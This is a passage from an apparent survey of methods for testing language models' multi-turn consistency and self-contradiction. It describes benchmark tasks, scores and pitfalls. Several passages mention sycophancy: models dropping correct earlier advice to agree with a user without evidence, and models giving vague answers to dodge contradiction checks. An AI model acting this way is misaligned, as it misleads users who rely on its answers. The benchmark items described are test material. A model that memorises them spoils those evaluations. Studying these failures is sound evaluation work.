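The pricing task is a harder version of the pottery class task. Over 38 turns, the monthly fee goes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99. The multiplier for the annual discount goes from 0.8 to 0.75, back to 0.8 and finally to 0.85. The annual price is the monthly fee × 12 × the multiplier, so the correct figure is 99 × 12 × 0.85 = 1,009.80. A model that returns the fee to 99 but keeps the original multiplier gets 950.40.

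Each task has between 3 and 176 weighted criteria. Ye and colleagues report both strict accuracy and weighted credit, which works like the Constraint Score but is given as a percentage. In the tasks on passing remarks, early action and distant references, a wrong main conclusion reduces the score to zero.

Between May and July 2026, Ye and colleagues ran 22 model configurations three times each. Some models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. The table gives results for seven configurations, in percent. The last six columns break the weighted credit down by failure type.

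| Model | Weighted credit | Strict accuracy | Passing remark | Latest values | Distant reference | Edits | Objects | Early action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 41.1 | 71.2 | 84.9 | 69.0 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 60.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 75.8 | 39.9 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 95.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 80.2 | 73.9 | 81.1 | 92.1 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 32.4 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 76.6 | 84.4 | 87.7 | 59.9 |
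| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.6 | 32.7 | 59.1 | 83.4 | 49.9 | 80.1 | 92.0 | 64.8 |
| Hy3, with reasoning | 67.2 | 24.4 | 55.4 | 79.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.9 | 11.8 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 58.4 | 44.4 | 56.2 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted credit, but its lead over Grok 4.5 was not statistically significant. GPT-5.5 met every criterion in only 41.1% of its responses. Part of the gap between its two scores comes from the length of the lists, since a model that met each of 60 independent criteria 98% of the time would meet all 60 in about 30% of its responses. The researchers also chose tasks partly for their difficulty, so 41.1% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 gets an ordinary conversation right.

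The separate columns are more informative than the totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same weighted credit, but Gemini is much better at distant references and Claude at tracking the latest values. After the user repeatedly changed a price, Gemini reported an old one, which Ye and colleagues trace to outdated values in its own earlier replies.

A language model labeled 1,875 real conversations to measure how common the six types are in practice. The conversations came from a pool that a filter had already marked as likely failures. The model found a substantive problem in 1,354 of them, and 643 of those problems (47.5%) matched one of the six types. The others included hallucinated claims, tool failures and refusals.

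### Forgetting an instruction or failing to apply it

In the flower task, the user says in turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch and never mentions it again. After more than 40 turns on skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten long-blooming flowers for the living room and bedroom, and suggests lilies and roses. The list passes the gate only if it leaves out every flower that is toxic to cats, including tulips and hyacinths.

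Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and identified lilies as toxic, but it still recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. It would have passed a test that checked only for lilies. If the test recorded only the failed gate, it would look as if Grok had forgotten the cat. Ye and colleagues attribute Grok's low score on passing remarks partly to gaps in its knowledge and partly to inconsistent use of constraints it had recognized.

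Two extra questions, each asked in a separate copy of the conversation, would help tell these causes apart. The tester could check memory by asking whether the user has any pets, and knowledge by asking which of 20 named flowers are toxic to cats. A model that answers both correctly and still recommends tulips has failed to apply that information.

The user in this task never asks for pet-safe flowers, so the model also has to infer the requirement from a remark about cat hair. A careful florist would make that inference, but because the user never stated the requirement, a failure is not clearly an instruction inconsistency. A tester who wants to measure only whether the model keeps following instructions should have the user say in turn 2, "I have a cat, so never suggest plants that are toxic to cats."

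Some of the other expected answers are disputable. The refund question, "Does it still go that way?", comes just after a discussion of a different kind of ticket, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the question shows that "it" means refund tickets. Many people would misread it too, and asking what "it" refers to would be a sensible response. In the quarantine task, the user says a manager wants a table of actions by batch, which a model could take as a new instruction that replaces the old rule. On tasks about early action, all 22 configurations scored between 49.8% and 64.8%, a much narrower range than for any other type. Ye and colleagues conclude that models tend to act too soon, but disagreement over what the user wants might explain part of the result.

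### Fixed history or own history

A tester also has to decide where the model's earlier replies come from. In a fixed history, they are prewritten and identical for every model, and the model being tested writes only the last reply. The alternative is to have the model write every reply itself.

Testing a model with its own earlier replies is closer to real use, where its mistakes stay in the conversation. But a model that writes the wrong price at turn 8 may copy it at turn 20, so one early mistake can lower the final score. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation about code. The user had received code for UMAP, a method of analyzing data, and then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the UMAP code, but it wrote correct code when the earlier reply was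 left out of the conversation.

A prepared script of user messages can stop making sense when the conversation includes the model's own earlier replies. If the next message is "shorten the second paragraph" and the model has written only one, it cannot comply. Laban and colleagues avoided this by having another language model play the user and choose which piece of the instruction to reveal next, but the models being tested then have different conversations.

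With a fixed history, every model gets the same conversation and writes only one reply per task instead of dozens. Jia and colleagues object that this prevents a model's own replies from affecting the rest of the conversation. The prewritten replies can also affect whether the model follows the instruction. If a user asks for every answer in French and the history contains 30 replies in French, the model can continue the pattern without using the instruction. If the prewritten replies are in English, they encourage the model to break the instruction.

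Hy-MultiTurn uses fixed history for the tasks on objects and distant references and the model's own history for the other four types, so its overall scores mix the two. For three of those four types, Ye and colleagues also tested 17 model configurations with the same user messages and three kinds of history: the model's own replies, replies written by GPT-5.5, and no replies. The table shows the average weighted credit.

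| Failure type | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a passing remark | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Using an outdated value | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Acting too early | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

When the user had revised a value, models did much better with their own earlier replies removed from the conversation. Kimi K2.5 with reasoning rose from 43.0% to 74.7%, and 14 of the 17 configurations improved. Replacing those replies with GPT-5.5's added almost nothing further, so the gain came mainly from removing the models' own. This is probably because a model's earlier summaries contain prices, dates or plans that the user later changed, and the model sometimes uses these instead of the current ones.

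For passing remarks, by contrast, GPT-5.5's replies raised the average by nine points. Ye and colleagues found that strong replies often turned a remark about a cat into an explicit condition, such as choosing only pet-safe plants, so the final request came after several reminders.

The experiment gives only weak support for keeping a model's own replies in the conversation to help it remember early constraints. Removing those replies lowered the average by three points, and eight of the 17 configurations did better without them. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 48.5% to 69.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 35.0% to 16.6%. Each figure comes from a single run and one judge model, so small differences between configurations mean little.

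If possible, testers should use both kinds of history with the same user messages. Testing with the model's own history gives a better estimate of what users will experience, but a fixed history is fairer for ranking models. Testers who can run only the fixed version should report which model or person wrote the earlier replies and whether those replies follow the instructions.

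## Testing self-consistency by asking the same model again

To test a model for self-contradiction, a tester can ask it the same question in two separate conversations and compare the answers. If one answer gives 1871 as the year a museum opened and the other gives 1874, at least one is false, and the tester knows this without looking up the museum. The method therefore works for questions without an answer key, such as those about obscure people or future events.

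Two answers contradict each other only if they describe the same thing, here the same opening of the same museum. The question also needs a factual answer. If a user asks twice for a short story and the heroine is a baker in one and a pilot in the other, the model has made no error.

### Comparing many answers

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model almost always picks the most likely word.

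Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this variation to look for factual errors. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. A judge model decided whether each new version supported each sentence of the original passage. Leaving aside unclear verdicts, which count as half,

inconsistency score of a sentence = (versions that do not support it) ÷ 20

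The method reached 93.4 out of 100 on a measure of how well these scores separate false sentences from true ones. Random scores would have reached 73.0, because 73% of the sentences contained an error.

A high score doesn't always mean the model contradicted itself, because a version that merely leaves out a detail also counts as not supporting it. A variant that tested for contradiction instead of missing support did almost as well, at 92.5.

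Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare short answers by meaning. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that entail each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. In the simpler version of their measure, p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, and 0.61 if seven give one answer and three give another. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, the method had an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

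The grouping can also treat a difference in detail as a conflict. In one example, the model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method put the two dates in separate groups and flagged the answer, although both can be true.

### Writing one sentence a second time

Longer texts are harder to compare. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model freely rewriting a sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. The two sentences can't conflict because they are about different things.

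Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, solve this by fixing the subject of the second sentence. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a description, for example of the computer scientist William T. Freeman. One sentence gives his date of birth as August 15, 1955.
2. A small program extracts a subject, a relation and an object from that sentence: "he", "was born" and the date.
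3. The tester hides the object. The model receives the text that came before the sentence and an instruction to write the next sentence so that it fills the gap in "(He; was born; _)". It writes, "He was born in 1960."
4. A judge model reads the earlier text and both sentences, explains whether they conflict and then answers yes or no.

Freeman was born in 1957, according to his Wikipedia page, so both sentences are wrong. Annotators found that both sentences were wrong in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. In the rest, one sentence was false, but the procedure doesn't show which.

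The instruction in step 3 has to leave the model some freedom, but not too much. Mündler and colleagues compared four versions on ChatGPT.

| Instruction for the second sentence | Share of sentences with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Continue the text | 5.1% |
| Rephrase the original sentence | 0.2% |
| Write questions about the original sentence, then answer them | 10.3% |
| Fill the gap left by the hidden object | 17.7% |

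Hiding only the object keeps the question the same and makes the model produce the answer again. A model told to continue the text often moves on to another subject, and one told to rephrase it repeats the date already in the prompt.

The 17.7% figure comes from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so it is now only of historical interest. The test covered 30 subjects, with three descriptions of each. The rate was 15.7% for GPT-4 and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. As the judge, ChatGPT detected contradictions with an F1 of about 80% across the four models tested. Vicuna-13B was a much worse judge and found only a quarter of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text.

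Annotators could not verify 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search. This is good evidence that the method finds errors that a checker relying on online text would struggle to confirm.

### What the second sentence doesn't show

The user in this example reads only one birth date. The model wrote the sentence with 1960 only because the tester asked for it, and Freeman's biography may be coherent without it. The 17.7% therefore measures how often the model gives a different answer when it has to produce the same fact again, not the share of sentences that contradict something else in the same text.

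The method can also miss a contradiction within the text the user reads. Suppose a biography says near the start that a woman was born in 1955 and near the end that she turned 50 in 2010. If the model produces the same two statements when asked again, both sentences pass. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that they compare only sentences generated at the same position in a text. A tester would have to compare sentences from different positions to catch this contradiction.

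Random word choice explains little of the instability. When ChatGPT wrote the original descriptions at temperature zero, the judge flagged 17.4% of sentences, compared with 18.3% at temperature 1. The second sentences were generated at temperature zero in both cases. Most of the conflicts must therefore have come from the change in the prompt.

### Changing the prompt but not the question

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied this effect by giving 16 open models the questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks of factual knowledge, using 10 to 50 versions of the prompt. Depending on the benchmark, they reordered or replaced the sample questions at the start, shuffled the answer options or paraphrased the text, none of which should affect the answer.

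They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different prompts lead to different answers on individual questions despite similar overall accuracy. They measure it in two ways:

ambiguity = (questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers) ÷ (all questions)

agreement on one question = probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer

They call the second measure "self-consistency" and treat a question as consistent if its agreement is at least 0.8. For example, if a model chooses option A under 18 of 20 prompts and option B under the other two, its agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The question counts as consistent, although it also counts toward ambiguity. With a split of 17 to 3, agreement falls to 0.745 and the question counts as inconsistent.

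The table gives results for two models on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Average accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% |

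On Med-HALT, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions. Llama 2's accuracy varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points. (The paper's running text gives 0.23, which its table lists for Llama 3.) Accuracy can stay this stable while answers change because gains and losses cancel out. If a model answers 35 of 100 questions correctly under each of two prompts but gets only 20 of them right both times, its accuracy is 35% under both prompts, although 30 questions have switched between right and wrong.

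One weakness of ambiguity as a measure is that it rises with the number of prompts. If a model gives its usual answer 98% of the time, independently for each prompt, about 18% of questions will be ambiguous after 10 prompts and 64% after 50. The number of prompts can't explain why ambiguity was higher on Med-HALT than on TruthfulQA, because Med-HALT had only 20 prompts and TruthfulQA had 50. Part of the difference might come from what Ganesh and colleagues changed. They shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT but only the sample questions on TruthfulQA, and a model that tends to choose the first option will often change its answer when the options are reordered.

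They also conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency and not correctness, but their results support a weaker claim. They tested four detection scores on three benchmarks, and 11 of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between consistent and inconsistent answers. However, six of the 12 also showed a significant difference between correct and incorrect answers. One of the scores is named after SelfCheckGPT but is computed only by asking the model whether its answer is correct, without generating any further versions, so its results are weak evidence about the original method.

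Retrieving documents for the model to read made answers more accurate overall, but it added a new source of inconsistency because paraphrased questions sometimes retrieved different documents. The models in the study are small by current standards, and the newest is Llama 3, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Testers still can't infer from a stable average that a model gives stable answers.

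### Asking linked questions

Two different questions can also expose an error if their answers depend on each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the general rule that if several questions are related in a known way, their true answers must also be related in a known way. For example, a team's chance of winning the World Cup can't be higher than its chance of surviving the group stage, so a model that puts these at 50% and 40% is wrong about at least one of them.

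The approach is especially useful for models that outperform people, because nobody can write a reliable answer key for them. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found positions that it evaluated very differently after they mirrored or rotated the board in ways that didn't affect the game.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten such rules to forecasts. The table shows four of the rules, with the share of checks that OpenAI's o1-mini failed on questions from prediction websites.

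| Relation | Rule for the probabilities | Checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 41% |

The failure rate depends on how large an inconsistency the tester tolerates. Suppose a model says that a bridge has a 70% chance of opening by June and, in a separate conversation, that it has a 45% chance of not opening by then. The two figures should add up to 100% but add up to 115%. Fluri and colleagues measure the gap directly:

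violation = |P(A) − (1 − P(not A))| = |0.70 − 0.55| = 0.15

They call a violation strong if it is above 0.2, so these forecasts don't reach that level.

Paleka and colleagues instead calculate how much money a bettor could be certain of making from the inconsistency. If the model bought a $1 ticket on each outcome at its own prices, the seller would collect $1.15 and pay out exactly $1, whatever happened to the bridge. Their formula assumes a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller:

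profit = −2 ln(√(P(A) × (1 − P(not A))) + √((1 − P(A)) × P(not A)))

= −2 ln(√(0.70 × 0.55) + √(0.30 × 0.45))

= −2 ln(0.6205 + 0.3674) ≈ 0.024

A check fails if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the result for answers of 50% and 60%. The bridge forecasts therefore fail. The same size of inconsistency gives a larger profit when an answer is close to 0% or 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% miss the correct total by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but the profit is 0.057 instead of 0.010.

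Because the thresholds differ, the two papers' failure rates aren't comparable. GPT-4's 10.9% rate of strong violations on Fluri and colleagues' negation pairs therefore doesn't show that it is a more consistent forecaster than o1-mini.

GPT-4 did much worse on questions linked by Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, with strong violations on 58.8% of them. When the researchers told it to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations fell to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases, and Bayes' rule showed no improvement. A model can get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general, so a test should include several relations and keep some of them out of training.

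### Reversed comparisons

Yes-or-no questions can test self-consistency without using the model's probabilities. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things, then reversed the order. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model said no in 198 of 200 responses, usually explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still said no in 126 of 200, in one case arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

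The full test has 4,834 pairs of questions about properties such as location and film release dates. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that leaning led to the wrong answer.

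The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates leave out many contradictions. If a model answers both questions at random, it will often contradict itself, but its accuracy will be about the same on each, so the pair won't be flagged. The researchers looked for systematic bias because they mainly wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, which is what "faithful" means in their title. A tester who wants to measure self-contradiction should also report how often the model gives the same answer to both questions.

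Ambiguous questions can produce false alarms. For example, if two books have several editions, a model may reasonably use different page counts in different answers. The rates were between 3.2% and 19.6% in an earlier version of the dataset and fell to their current range after the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining material is ambiguous, so the lowest rates may be largely due to ambiguous questions.

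### Models that are consistently wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Ganesh and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

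Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common consistent errors are, counting an error as consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend continues in newer models, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

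Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones, no better than guessing. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected consistent errors as those on which the answers did not vary. They are still a useful warning, because a user who treats agreement as a sign of truth will trust these errors.

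Asking a second model would expose many of these consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But this checks facts rather than self-consistency, since a disagreement between two models isn't a self-contradiction.

If two answers truly conflict, at least one must be wrong, so asking again can reveal errors even though answers that agree may also be wrong. Fluri and colleagues accept this limit and compare their checks to software testing, where finding no bugs doesn't prove that a program has none. Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule made them more consistent on that rule but did not reliably make them more accurate.

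The objection is serious for anyone who uses consistency as a substitute for checking facts. It matters less for measuring self-contradiction, because answers that repeat the same error do not contradict each other.

A model can also avoid contradictions by giving uninformative answers. One that answers 50% to every forecasting question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and one that always answers "I don't know" never contradicts itself. This seems to explain part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low contradiction rate on reversed comparisons. With a short reasoning budget, it gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with a much longer budget, and the longer budget produced slightly more flagged pairs. Testers should report how often the model gave a definite answer, and its accuracy where an answer key exists, alongside the contradiction rate.

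## Finding contradictions inside one text, conversation or agent run

Asking a question twice shows whether a model changes its answer, but a user usually reads only one answer. To check whether a single answer, a long conversation or the record of an agent's work contradicts itself, a tester has to find two conflicting passages among many compatible ones.

### When two passages contradict each other

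Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wrote detailed criteria for a judge model that reads answers to questions about images. Two passages form a "hard contradiction" only if they meet all of these conditions:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They apply under the same conditions, at the same time and with the same way of measuring.
- They cannot both be true.
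- The model has not withdrawn either one or offered it as a mere alternative, so both still stand.

The judge also has to identify the two passages that contradict each other. In one example, a user asks where a white-haired person with glasses stands in a row. The answer lists that person as item four and then concludes that they are fifth. In another, the answer derives x = 3 and confirms it by substitution, but then gives x = 5 as the result.

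A wrong answer is a contradiction only if it conflicts with something else in the text. Hedging is not a contradiction. If an answer dates a bronze vessel to "possibly late Shang" but doesn't rule out early Western Zhou, it mentions two periods without asserting either. An answer can also place an object on the viewer's left and on the right from the object's own point of view, as long as it makes clear which point of view it is using each time.

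*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) applies the withdrawal condition to written reasoning. A judge model receives the reasoning as a list of steps and marks a step as an unresolved contradiction if a later step conflicts with it and the tested model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. If the tested model identifies its mistake and changes direction, the judge records "backtracking" instead. A later step that only refines an earlier one doesn't count as a contradiction.

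Salimi and colleagues found more unresolved contradictions in reasoning that led to wrong answers, even in the first steps, and call this the earliest sign of an eventual error. But the judge marks the earlier of the two conflicting steps, which it can do only after reading the later one, so the measure can't be used to predict an error while the model is still on its first steps. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not systematically test the judge's accuracy.

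### Refinements, changes of mind and changes of emphasis

Suppose a user is planning a walk and a model makes two statements about the same trail.

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| The trail is about 12 km long. | The trail is 11.8 km long. | No, the second figure refines the first |
| The trail suits beginners. | With this much snow, beginners should avoid it. | No, the conditions have changed |
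| The trail is worth walking for the view. | The waterfall is a highlight of the trail. | No, only the emphasis has changed |
| The view is the best thing about the trail. | The waterfall is the best thing about the trail. | Yes, unless "best" means something different each time |
| Dogs are allowed. | I was wrong earlier. Dogs are banned. | No, the model has withdrawn the first statement |
| Dogs are allowed. | Leave your dog at home, because the trail bans dogs. | Yes |

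A changed answer is harder to judge when the model doesn't explicitly correct the earlier one. Suppose the model writes that dogs are allowed, the user sends a photo of a sign that bans them, and the model replies, "Then you'll have to leave the dog at home." Any reader can tell which statement now stands and why, so it is reasonable to treat the first as withdrawn.

Suppose the user sends no photo and writes, "Are you sure? I thought dogs were banned." The model apologizes and agrees. It has withdrawn its first statement, so this is not a self-contradiction under the criteria above, even though the user gave no evidence. It may be sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users regardless of the facts.

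*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), which tests spoken conversations, instead counts a failure when a model abandons its own earlier statement without justification, so the apology would fail. Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things. Testers can apply either rule if they record whether the model withdrew the earlier statement and whether the user gave it a reason to.

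### Why comparing every pair produces false alarms

These criteria apply once somebody has picked out two passages to compare. The obvious way to search a whole text is to split it into atomic claims and have a judge compare every pair, which for 60 claims means 1,770 comparisons, as noted earlier.

Suppose two of those pairs are real contradictions. The judge catches 90% of real contradictions and wrongly flags only 1% of the other pairs. On average it will raise 1.8 correct alarms and about 17.7 false ones:

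share of alarms that are correct = (2 × 0.90) ÷ (2 × 0.90 + 1,768 × 0.01) = 1.8 ÷ 19.48 ≈ 9%

For half the alarms to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about one pair in 1,000.

The usual remedy is to compare only claims about the same subject. If the 60 claims fall into 12 groups of five, only 120 pairs need checking. If both contradictions lie within groups, the same judge raises about 1.2 false alarms, and 60% of its alarms are correct. However, this method misses contradictions between claims in different groups. For example, a biography's claim that a composer never left Norway might be grouped under "travel", and its claim that she studied in Vienna for two years under "education".

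A tester can also send every flagged pair to a second judge. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, about 90% of the pairs flagged by both would be real contradictions, and both would flag 81% of all real contradictions. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an ambiguous pair that misleads one judge will often mislead the other.

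In a conversation, a tester usually needs to compare the claims in the newest reply only with each other and with those in earlier replies. If the newest reply contains five claims and the earlier replies contain 55, there are 285 pairs to check. The tester doesn't need to compare the earlier replies with each other again if each one was checked when it appeared.

Pairwise comparison also misses contradictions that involve three or more claims. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an answer gives the number of circles in a picture as six, then lists three on the left and four on the right. Any two of these atomic claims can be true together, but all three cannot. Checking every group of three among 60 claims would take 34,220 comparisons. A judge that reads the whole answer at once could catch this by adding three and four.

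### Judges that read the whole answer

A judge that reads the whole answer can still report false contradictions. Wang and colleagues tested several judges on 2,500 answers that people had labeled. Seed-2.0-Pro, the judge they chose for their benchmark, was correct in 53.7% of the contradictions it reported. Another model, Hy3, was correct in 48.8% of its reports and found 69.8% of the contradictions the annotators had marked. Hy3 was more reliable when it reported leaked reasoning, such as "let me look again" in a finished answer. It was correct in 98.7% of those reports.

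Three initial judges had disagreed on about 30% of the test answers, so the set was harder than a random sample. But it also contained an unusually high share of faulty answers. Where contradictions are rarer, if a judge wrongly flags the same share of sound answers, an even smaller share of its reports will be correct.

Wang and colleagues then used Seed-2.0-Pro to judge 25 models on the PatternEval benchmark, each with its reasoning mode on and off. PatternEval has 2,415 prompts with images, chosen because they tend to provoke badly written answers. The table shows how often the judge reported a contradiction in the final answers of six models.

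| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The gap between the smallest and strongest models is too large for the judge's errors to explain. The ranking among the strongest models is much less reliable, because GPT-5.5's rate with reasoning off corresponds to about 18 answers, and a judge that is wrong about half the time could have mislabeled many of them.

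The rates also leave out contradictions inside leaked reasoning, because the judge records only the leak. With its reasoning mode off, Kimi K2.6 leaked reasoning in 47.4% of its answers, so its low contradiction rate isn't evidence that those answers were coherent.

Training against contradictions had mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained two small models with a reward for correct answers and penalties for four faults, including contradiction. The share of answers with at least one fault fell in both models. The contradiction rate fell from 13.0% to 11.0% in the 4-billion-parameter model but rose from 9.7% to 10.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model. One reason for the mixed results may be that the penalty for a contradiction was less than half the penalty for leaked reasoning or repetition.

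### MultiChallenge: contradiction or deference?

In a conversation, a model can also contradict something it wrote several turns earlier. The best-known test of this is one part of MultiChallenge, a benchmark that Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, built from 273 conversations of up to ten turns. The conversations fall into four categories:

| Category | Conversations | What the model has to do |
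|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | 113 | Use a detail that the user mentioned earlier, such as a nut allergy |
| Instruction retention | 69 | Keep following an instruction from the first turn |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | Revise the right version of a plan, email or piece of code |
| Self-coherence | 50 | Stay consistent with earlier replies and not simply agree with the user |

The published example of self-coherence is a conversation about setting up an e-reader. An early reply tells the user to connect to Wi-Fi and then register the device. In the last message, the user says the e-reader is connected and asks whether choosing a book is the only thing left to do. Most of the models agreed, although the user had not mentioned registering the device.

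The researchers tested six models and had people grade the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on self-coherence, passing 45.5% of the items. OpenAI's o1-preview passed 34.1%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each passed 13.6%. These percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 44, not 50, so they may come from an earlier version of the set. With so few items, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so Claude's lead over o1-preview could be due to chance.

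The low scores partly reflect how Sirdeshmukh and colleagues selected the items. They kept a conversation only if at least three of these same six models failed it. If the models had repeated those results in the final test, their average score could not have exceeded 50% in any category. The scores therefore don't show how often the models contradict themselves in ordinary conversations.

The e-reader item also mixes two causes of failure. The model may have lost track of its earlier advice, or it may have remembered the advice but deferred to the user. Changing only the last message would help separate them:

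| User's last message | Correct response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "It's connected. What's left to do?" | Register it, then choose a book | The model has lost track of the earlier advice |
| "It's connected, so I just need to choose a book, right?" | No, register it first | Deference, if the model passed the neutral version |
| "It's connected, so I register it and then choose a book, right?" | Yes | The model objects even when the user is right |

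MultiChallenge uses a fixed conversation history, so the model being tested did not write the earlier replies it is supposed to stay consistent with. One of six models wrote the original replies, and human editors often changed them. A tested model that disagrees with one of these replies hasn't strictly contradicted itself, and if the reply was wrong, the model should correct it. Self-coherence items should therefore use earlier replies that are clearly correct.

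Scores on the whole benchmark have since risen a lot. Scale AI, the company behind it, revised 54 items and changed the judge model in early 2026, so newer results aren't directly comparable with the original ones. In March, *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at 65.7% and suggested that about 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods. By April, Muse Spark had reached 75.5% on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* ranking. In October, Scale Labs listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 82.0% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%.

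Those overall scores are a poor measure of self-coherence. Gupta and Siegel reported that models had improved most on inference memory and instruction retention, while self-coherence and versioned editing remained "stubbornly difficult". They gave no separate self-coherence figure for the leading models. The original paper weighted the four categories equally in its average. If the ranking still does, a model with 82% overall could score as low as 28% on self-coherence.

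The spoken version of the benchmark does report self-coherence separately. Gosai and colleagues focused on realistic conversations rather than contrived attempts to trick the model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best overall score, 54.7%, but passed only 41.0% of the self-coherence items, compared with 54.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. The pass rate on self-coherence fell from 33.3% in shorter conversations to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes of user audio, though the groups compared are probably small. The paper lists 117 self-coherence conversations, but its self-coherence percentages fit a total of 83, the number it lists for a different category.

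### What a checker needs to remember

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, built a checker that follows a conversation turn by turn. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the newest reply into atomic claims.
2. It checks each claim against a reference document and a running list of claims from earlier turns.
3. It sorts claims that it can't verify into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, abstention, and opinions or personal experiences.
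4. It adds the verified claims, opinions and personal experiences to the running list and discards the rest.

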